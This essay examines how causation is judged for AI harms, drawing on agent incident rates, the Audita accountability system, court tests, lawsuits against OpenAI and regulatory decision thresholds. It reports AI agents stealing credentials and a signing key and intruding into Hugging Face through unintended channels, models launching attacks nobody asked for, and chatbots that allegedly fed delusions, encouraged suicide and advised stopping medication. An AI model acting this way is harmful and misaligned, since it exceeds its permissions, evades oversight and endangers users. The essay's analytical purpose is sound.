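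Anthropic's July review found incidents in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times higher, but the two rates are not a fair comparison of safety. Anthropic's agents reached the internet only because of a mistake in the set-up, and presumably most of the other runs gave them no such opportunity. A useful comparison would count only runs in which an agent could have reached a real target. Such rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce, since investigators would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 23,500.

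A comparison of two models under the same conditions is easier to interpret. Suppose researchers run an older and a newer model 50 times each in a simulation. The newer model carries out an attack nobody asked for in 15 runs, and the older one does so in three. The risk ratio is 5, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. On the probability-raising account, using the newer model instead of the older one causes more attacks in this test.

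Such a result would not show how often the models would attack in ordinary use, where they would face real targets and have their usual safeguards. If the safeguards stop nearly all attacks by both models, the difference in their attack rates could almost disappear. The ratio of the rates could also be larger in ordinary use if the newer model were better at getting past the safeguards.

### Building a causal test into the record

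Reruns are easier to plan if investigators know which messages influenced which actions. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose recording this as it happens. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a harm, Audita handles pre-emption by discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest changes to the remaining messages that would have prevented the harm, and reruns the system to check them.

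Du and Chen's method gives each cause a grade of 1 divided by the number of messages that must be changed or held fixed to show that the outcome depended on that cause. A command that was necessary by itself gets 1. If either of two commands would have been enough to produce the outcome, both have to be changed, so each gets one half. Du and Chen prove that, in the kinds of incident they model, their method identifies the same causes as the NESS test.

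Grades can be very small in a large group. Suppose the Hugging Face attack would have succeeded with any 100 of the 700 agents. Preventing it would have meant removing 601 of them, so each would get a grade of 1/601. If the 700 agents counted as one participant, that participant would get 1, and so would OpenAI's decision to resume the tests. Someone has to decide whether to grade agents, models or companies before calculating the grades. The grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

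Du and Chen also show why causing a harm should not be enough for blame. A malicious agent could follow a rule to do something harmful whenever a certain colleague sends a message, cite that message, and otherwise behave. The colleague's innocent message would be a but-for cause of the harm, and an honest rerun would confirm it with a grade of 1. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if it caused the harm and broke a rule that applied to it. A supervisor's failure to send a required stop command can also count as a cause, which would matter for a decision like not halting OpenAI's test in June.

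In trials with groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a standard method, in which a language model judges who was at fault. Audita also identified the causes that Du and Chen had planted in simulated robot accidents. Because they created those accidents themselves, this result mainly shows that the software applies their definition correctly, not that the definition is right for real disputes.

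Audita's guarantees also depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals the keys used to sign those messages. The Hugging Face incident would have strained all three. The main model was unavailable, the agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not intended, and they stole credentials, including a signing key for one of OpenAI's internal services.

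## What courts and laws require as proof of cause

Courts usually have to decide what caused a harm without being able to rerun the events. In a civil case over an AI system, the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's carelessness or a defect in its product caused the harm. Judges have developed several tests for causation, based on different accounts of what a cause is.

| Test | What the claimant has to show | Closest account |
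|---|---|---|
| But-for | The harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct | Necessary cause, in the particular case |
| Substantial factor | The conduct contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way | Usually necessary cause, but NESS when causes overlap |
| Material contribution to damage | The conduct was one of several that together produced the harm | NESS |
| Material increase in risk | The conduct made the harm more likely | Probability-raising |
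| Doubling of risk | The risk ratio is above 2 | Probability-raising, used as evidence of a necessary cause |
| Proximate cause | The harm was foreseeable and closely enough connected to the conduct | None, because this test limits responsibility for causes |

None of these tests requires a sufficient cause, so a developer cannot disprove causation by showing that most users come to no harm.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

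The but-for test is the usual starting point in England and the United States, but California's standard jury instructions use the term "substantial factor", defined as one "that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which makes the instruction amount to a but-for test. Judges leave out that sentence when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, and the instruction then works much like the NESS test.

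The sentence could decide Owen's case if his brother had given him the same wrong advice as the chatbot. Jurors would have to clear the chatbot if they heard the sentence, but could find that the chatbot contributed if they did not.

California's test also governed the K.G.M. trial of 2026, in which a woman sued social media companies whose platforms she had used as a child. She argued that features such as autoplay, likes and algorithmic recommendations were designed to keep her on the platforms, and that her addiction contributed to her mental health problems. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta and Google liable and that the companies plan to appeal. Jurors did not have to find that the platforms were the main cause of her problems. Other troubles in her life would have ruled out the platforms as a legal cause only if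 those troubles would have done her the same harm without the platforms.

The verdict concerns one woman and does not establish how often social media harms children. *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (Matias and Penney, 2025) discusses the role of scientific evidence about causes in lawsuits over technology. A randomised trial that switched off autoplay for half of its participants could show a court whether autoplay harms people on average. Jurors deciding whether autoplay harmed K.G.M. would also need to know her history, such as whether her symptoms began before she joined the platforms.

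### When the but-for test would clear every wrongdoer

Suppose three companies had each carelessly left one of the three faults in the earlier break-in, any two of which were enough to let the attacker in. Under the but-for test, the victim could not recover damages from any of them.

English courts can avoid this result by asking whether each company materially contributed to the damage. They already do so in some cases of industrial disease and medical negligence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed the approach as a more general principle. The approach corresponds to the weak necessity of the NESS test.

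In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords considered claims by workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and no scientist could tell whose asbestos had triggered the disease. The judges held that a worker only had to show that an employer had materially increased the risk, which is a probability-raising standard.

In *Sienkiewicz* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a woman whose employer had raised her risk of mesothelioma about 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment, an excess fraction of about 15%. Her family won, but would have lost if the court had required a doubling of risk. Courts that look for a doubled risk keep the but-for test and treat the risk ratio as evidence that it is met, although the probability of necessity can exceed one half at a lower ratio.

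If a court applied *Fairchild* to Ruth's crisis, she could win with her risk ratio of 1.5. So could each of the 30 users per 100,000 who had a crisis, although the chatbot added only ten crises on balance. The House of Lords addressed a similar problem in *Barker* (2006) by making each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created. If the chatbot's developer paid a third of the damages in each of the 30 claims, it would pay the equivalent of ten full claims. Parliament soon reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma, so that victims could recover full damages from any one responsible employer.

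### How English law would treat AI

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology, published a legal statement on the subject, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement covers only unintended harm. It does not bind judges, but Mills & Reeve predicts in *FutureProof* (2026) that it will influence them.

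The taskforce concludes that the but-for test generally works for AI. It expects difficulty when a system is too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise, but considers this no worse than the difficulties courts face in other cases.

Sometimes cause is hard to prove because records are missing. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that English judges can read a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty made the claim hard to prove. They might therefore treat a developer's evidence this way if it should have logged a system's inputs and did not. The rule would help the claimant in a case like the bromide poisoning only if the developer was at fault for the missing record of the conversation. Experts can also fill some gaps in the records by rerunning the system.

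The taskforce suggests that courts might extend *Fairchild* to AI when the science cannot establish what caused the harm. This would suit chatbots less well than it may seem, because the harder question, as in the bromide case, is what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. Courts already decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, for example when a patient claims she would have refused an operation if her surgeon had warned her of the risks.

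A claim can also succeed when the user is found partly responsible. In one of the taskforce's examples, a driver follows a route planned by an AI system, despite knowing that the route is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The court would probably reduce the damages because of the driver's negligence. This rule lets a judge accept both the route and the driver's decision as causes.

### Two deaths with separate causes

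In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in California state court. According to Legal Newsline, the federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT assured Soelberg he was not crazy, told him that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The complaint claims that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with the chatbot.

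The complaint also describes Soelberg as "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly created. On Mackie's account, his readiness is one more condition in the set and does not stop the chatbot from being a cause. It matters more on the but-for test, because the readier he was to believe such things, the more likely he would have come to believe them anyway. His estate has to show that, more likely than not, he would not have acted on those beliefs without ChatGPT.

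OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the similar state case. He refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's death by encouraging delusions and self-harm. The ruling lets both cases continue and does not decide what caused either death.

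A jury could find that the chatbot's replies caused Adams's death but not her son's. Suppose jurors think it 60% likely that Adams would have lived without the replies, but only 45% likely that her son would have, because they believe he might have killed himself anyway. Her estate would then succeed on causation and his would fail, even though both claims rest on the same conversations and face the same standard of proof. If the evidence showed instead that he killed himself only because he had killed her, a but-for cause of her death would probably be a but-for cause of his too.

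OpenAI's motion was about the overlap between the courts. The company set out a causal defence in an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them about those thoughts. OpenAI denies this. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argues that, to the extent the death had any cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused it "in whole or in part". According to Mandagere, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT advised him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

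If the misuse was only part of the cause, ChatGPT could be another part. To win on the but-for test, OpenAI needs jurors to doubt that Adam would have lived without the replies his parents complain of. Evidence that he was already at serious risk would strengthen its case. The referrals to crisis resources support OpenAI's claim that it took precautions, and they may have lowered his risk, but other replies in the same conversations could still have been a but-for cause of his death.

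### Advice about medicines and drugs

An epilepsy case filed in October 2026 has a record that the bromide case lacked. The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer, allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died soon after her last dose. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, the drug level in her body was far below the usual therapeutic range.

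Her parents have to prove that she would have lived if she had kept taking her medication, because sudden unexpected death can also happen to people who take theirs. They also have to prove that she would have kept taking it without ChatGPT's advice. Suppose stopping the drug makes such a death four times as likely. If we take the excess fraction as the probability of necessity, it is 75% likely that stopping was necessary for her death. If it is also 60% likely that she would not have stopped without the advice, the probability that both are true is 45%, which is below 50%, so the claim fails.

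The chat history supports both sides on the second link. Wan had her own reason to stop taking the drug, since she feared it was affecting her speech ahead of job interviews. But *The New York Times* found that she expressed concern about stopping at least 158 times, which suggests that a firm warning might have changed her mind. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model involved was an older version, that newer ones better recognise when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. These points are more about what the company should have done than about what caused her death.

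Sam Nelson, a young Californian, died in 2025 from an overdose of several substances. His family alleges that ChatGPT advised him about using drugs together. If the mixture killed him and would not have done so with any one substance missing, each substance was a but-for cause. If fewer substances would have been enough to kill him, some may have been causes only on the NESS test. A toxicologist can help determine which substances were causes, but not whether Nelson would have taken the same mixture without the alleged advice. A defendant can argue that someone already using several drugs might well have combined them anyway, and Nelson's family would need evidence from his conversations and earlier habits to answer that.

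### When a user commits a crime

A defendant whose conduct was a but-for cause can still escape liability if the harm was unforeseeable or if someone else's free decision came between the conduct and the harm. American lawyers treat both limits as questions of *proximate cause*. These limits are central to the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people.

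Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims of the Florida State University (FSU) shooting, alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack. Her complaint also says that the chatbot "failed to connect the dots", or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise such a threat. She said in a statement that OpenAI knew this would happen (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

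In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three more suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi, the widow in the shooting suit, replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

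The claim that ChatGPT supplied information and the claim that it failed to recognise a threat require different evidence. If the gunman would have found the same facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers were not a but-for cause. They could still be causes under the NESS test if he used them, as in the gun seller's case. To prove that the failure to recognise the threat was a cause, the claimants would have to show that a better system would have spotted the danger, that OpenAI would have alerted someone, and that this person could have acted in time. The case of the crewman and the life preserver involves the same kind of uncertainty.

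English law would probably favour OpenAI on the question of the gunman's own decision. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. A developer would be in a similar position unless its system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. The comparison is weakest for the claim about a missed threat, because a chatbot, unlike a knife, processes messages that may reveal what its user is planning.

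The taskforce takes a stricter view of harm that an AI system does autonomously. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere explains that the taskforce compares the system to a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm. On this reasoning, OpenAI could not easily blame the intrusion into Hugging Face on its agents' choices, particularly since staff had seen suspicious activity in similar tests weeks earlier.

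None of these lawsuits against OpenAI had produced a finding on causation by late November 2026. The company was then asking the Florida court to dismiss the amended Florida State suits, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

### How people divide causation between humans and AI

If such cases reach trial, jurors will bring their own ideas of what a cause is, and California's instruction allows for this by referring to what a reasonable person would consider. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on these ideas with British and American volunteers. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and estimated how likely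 the losses would have been without that party.

In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system decided to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and the user 42. The next two experiments varied who made the decisions.

| What happened in the story | Causality rating of the human | Causality rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
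| Human tells AI to hack accounts, and AI does | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks AI for money, and AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts, and human does | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks human for money, and human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

Participants treated a party that freely chose the crime as the main cause. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less autonomous than a person, who could have refused.

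These ratings do not follow the but-for test. When the human ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22 out of 100), but they still rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. Their judgements seem to depend partly on intention and control, which lawyers usually consider separately from factual causation.

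The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or failed to run the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. They rated the user as less causal than in the version without a developer, and the difference was clear when the user had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth experiment, the story split the AI system into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user a causality rating of 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as a single system.

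Participants may have divided causality among the causes as if it were a fixed amount, although nobody told them to. Under the but-for test, an additional cause does not make the user's request any less necessary for the harm. A lawyer could exploit this habit of dividing causality by describing a system as many components or as one.

The change from 51 to 25 is less reliable than a comparison within one experiment, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately. The average age was about 38 in the second experiment and 45 in the fifth. The paper also contains small errors, such as reporting 159 recruits for the second experiment when the groups add up to 162. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the larger differences in the table. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions and deliberate together, any of which could weaken or strengthen these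 intuitions.

### The wording of statutes

Legislators often choose broader causal language for reporting duties than courts use for awarding damages. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. On a natural reading, "indirectly" includes harm that results from a person's decision to rely on the system, as when a doctor accepts its wrong reading of a scan. The harm must still result from the system, but the standard of proof is low, because a company that provides a high-risk system must report an incident once it finds a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

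The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes the link easier to prove. If a product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they need to prove is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

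Suppose a court accepted that Owen's chatbot was a defective product because it called dangerous drug combinations safe. A bleeding stomach is typical of the damage such a defect would cause, so the court would presume causation. The developer would then have to prove that Owen already had the packet open and meant to take the tablets regardless. The causal standard would not change, but the developer would lose if nobody could establish what Owen had intended.

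Owen would have more trouble in England. According to Mills & Reeve, the strict liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 cover only tangible products and are unlikely to apply to most chatbots. The EU considered a separate directive on AI liability that would have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but abandoned it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model "will materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind involves a model giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. A model that supplied one needed part of a plot could meet this definition even if other people supplied the rest, as it could under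 the NESS test. The law concerns risks, so it does not require that anyone has already been harmed.

SB 53 also brings back part of the but-for test. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. The law thus specifies what to imagine in place of the model's answer, which the ordinary but-for test leaves open. An uplift trial that matched this exclusion would give its comparison group internet access without any AI.

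The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". Harm done by an intervening person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act largely into line with California's law, including its wording on material contribution.

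## How strict the standard should be

Courts work with a fixed standard of proof, but regulators and AI companies often have to decide for themselves how sure they must be before they restrict a system.

### The costs of being wrong

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. No hypothesis is ever certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

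Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers face it long before they reach a conclusion. She discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists have examined the rats' liver slides at least three times and reached different tumour counts. In 1990 a panel of seven could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Dioxin looks safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless than if they call them all cancers. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its limits on dioxin.

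Someone deciding whether an ambiguous message to ChatGPT is a sign of psychosis faces the same choice. With a looser rule, they find more of the people in danger but raise more false alarms.

### Who should weigh the costs

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objects that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. If she tells both that there is a 2% chance of live virus, each can make the right decision.

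Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept such hypotheses either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) give a more practical version of the reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. To calculate a probability, researchers have to choose which data to trust, which models to use and how many sources of error to consider. Considering fewer sources of error gives a more definite answer, but one that is more likely to be wrong. Steele also concludes, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgements.

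The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that scientists can largely avoid value judgments if they express their uncertainty carefully enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* notes that his proposal does not address choices made earlier in the research, such as how to classify a rat's liver.

Jeffrey's advice is still good for the last step. "A 78% chance that AI access helps" is more useful to a regulator than "no significant effect", because people with different stakes can apply their own thresholds to it. But the figure also depends on the researchers' earlier choices, so they should publish those too.

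Critics worry that scientists who make value judgements will impose their own politics on others. Hicks and colleagues suggest that scientists could instead use values that the public has endorsed through its institutions, such as protecting health, which is an environmental agency's legal duty.

### When the evidence is strong enough to act

Suppose a regulator is considering limits on late-night use of a chatbot. The limits would cost $1 million whether or not the chatbot is harmful. If it is harmful, they would prevent $10 million of harm.

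Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm, each compared with making the right choice. F is $1 million. M is $9 million, because a regulator who wrongly does nothing allows $10 million of harm but saves the $1 million that the limits would have cost.

If p is the probability that the chatbot is harmful, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F if the regulator imposes the limits and pM if it does not. It should impose them when

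pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the probability of harm is 5%, the expected loss from error is 0.95 with the limits and 0.45 without them, so the regulator should not impose them. If the probability is 30%, the expected losses are 0.7 and 2.7, so it should. This is a simple case of the rule Jeffrey uses, to choose the action with the best expected result.

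When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as in a civil court. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

M depends on the interventionist question of how much harm the restriction would prevent. If half of the harm would happen anyway because people would switch to another chatbot at night, the limits would prevent only $5 million of harm. M would be 4, and the threshold would rise to 0.2. The answer affects how sure the regulator has to be, but not the definition of a cause.

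### Why 5% significance is a different threshold

A significance level limits the rate of false alarms only among cases with no real effect, whereas the decision threshold applies to the probability that there is a harm, given everything the regulator knows. Rudner does not clearly separate the two in a footnote that describes the 5% level as a willingness to be wrong once in twenty times.

Suppose researchers investigate 1,000 suspected harms, of which 200 are real. With 30% power and a 5% significance threshold, they get a significant result for 60 of the real harms and 40 of the 800 others. So 40% of their significant results are false alarms, rather than 5%. They also miss 140 real harms, which make up about 16% of their 900 nonsignificant results.

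| Power of the studies | Chance that the harm is real after a significant result | Chance after a nonsignificant result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |

A regulator with a 10% threshold should act after a nonsignificant result if it came from one of the weaker studies, but not if it came from a stronger study. These percentages also depend on how many of the suspected harms were real to begin with, which a p-value does not measure.

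The size of the effect matters too. The 78% from the Active Site trial is only the probability that AI access helps at all. A rough calculation from the trial's pooled interval gives about a 7% probability that AI access at least doubles novices' chances of completing the core tasks. If only a doubling would be dangerous, a regulator with a 10% threshold should use the 7% figure and not act on this evidence.

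When several sizes of effect matter, the regulator can weight each by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a system does no harm, a 25% chance that it does $1 million of harm and a 5% chance that it does $100 million. The expected harm is $5.25 million, and $5 million of that comes from the least likely outcome. The regulator would learn little from knowing only that there is a 30% chance of some harm.

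### The case for strictness

Some earlier warnings about AI were followed by little apparent harm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. False alarms like this are a reason to think the next warning is less likely to be right, although a single case is weak evidence. The nine-month delay was also a fairly minor mistake.

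Other mistakes could do much more harm, and not only to AI companies. If a chatbot persuades some of its users to call a doctor, limits on its use could cause some of the crises they are meant to prevent. Safeguards against biological weapons also block legitimate questions from scientists. Righetti notes in a post for METR that this problem will matter more as AI becomes more useful for research.

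The formula can also justify almost anything if M is large enough. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. For an event that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell whether its probability is 0.05% or 0.2%, so the decision rests on a guess. Jeffrey sees the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes faith worthwhile. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them.

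The *minimax* rule, an alternative that needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the chatbot example, imposing the limits leads to a loss of at most 1 and doing nothing to a loss of at most 9, so the regulator would impose them. But the regulator would impose them even if excellent evidence had made harm very unlikely. Jeffrey considers the rule too pessimistic for general use.

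These difficulties help explain why many people want solid evidence before governments act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several examples of this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though they disagree with it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and worried about American competitiveness.

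### Marginal risk

Many of the same people ask for evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to existing risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open foundation models are general-purpose AI models that anyone can download. The paper recommends that anyone assessing their misuse should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state any uncertainties and assumptions.

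A language model that repeats facts about dangerous viruses from Wikipedia adds little risk by this measure. Image models add a lot, because they let people with no special skills make sexual images of a particular person without consent. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but such findings need regular updates as models improve.

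The requirement to count only marginal risk concerns the causal standard. It resembles a but-for test for whole populations, because it leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. It also fits the formula, in which M depends on how much harm a restriction would prevent. The standard of proof, which is a separate choice, determines how sure we must be that the added risk exists.

Some participants in the debate do not separate the question of what to measure from the question of how much evidence to require before acting. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined left their analysis of marginal risk incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show an increase in risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further, saying that governments should depart from existing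 rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". A regulator could agree with him about what to measure and still act when there is a 10% chance that the added risk is serious.

Using the previous model as the baseline can also hide a growing danger. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk for this reason. A fixed baseline also helps. Anthropic, for example, compares its models with the tools of 2023.

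### When demands for evidence cause delay

Casper and colleagues argue that an overly strict standard leads policy makers to systematically neglect some risks. They cite tobacco and fossil fuels as precedents. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", more than a decade after Doll and Hill began publishing evidence of its harms.

The tobacco precedent shows that people can use calls for more research to stall, but it doesn't show that the evidence against AI is as strong as the evidence against cigarettes was. Doll and Hill had found a tenfold risk ratio, and the population data on chatbots show nothing close to that.

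The argument that the available evidence is biased is more persuasive. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect openly racist statements by a language model, but not subtle differences in how it describes people from different groups.

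Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At the 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Even a controlled experiment can miss a harm that matters. Douglas notes that the dioxin study had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, the researchers would expect half an extra case among 50, far too few to detect. A regulator who insisted on a statistically significant result would call that dose safe, although it could cause 10,000 extra cancers in a million people if they responded as the rats did.

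Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they go about it (process regulation). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They recommend 15 kinds of process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

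This follows from the formula if such rules impose little burden. When a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% probability is enough to justify acting. Process rules also produce information that improves later decisions, a benefit the formula leaves out.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of mistakenly requiring a company to register "practically negligible". That seems right if a few large companies each have to fill in one form. The claim is less obvious for all 15 measures together, and they do not estimate the total cost. They reply that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures.

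The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, is one of the main targets of this criticism, but it proposes a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to require companies to disclose more about safety, to monitor harms after release and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. The remaining disagreement is largely about which measures impose so little burden that governments should adopt them now.

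### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Suppose two people agree that a model has a 30% probability of causing serious harm, and both count 95% certainty as proof. If one requires proof of danger to block the model's release and the other requires proof of safety to allow it, the first would let the company release the model and the second would not. Whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%, the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

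A single threshold based on F and M would remove this gap in theory, but the burden of proof would still affect what evidence exists. A company that has to prove its model is safe has a reason to pay for a large trial, while a company that can keep offering its model until someone proves it dangerous may be better off with a small trial or none.

OpenAI has sometimes accepted the burden of showing that a model is not dangerous. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, as having "High" biological capability and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls.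 It rated Astra "Critical" in September.

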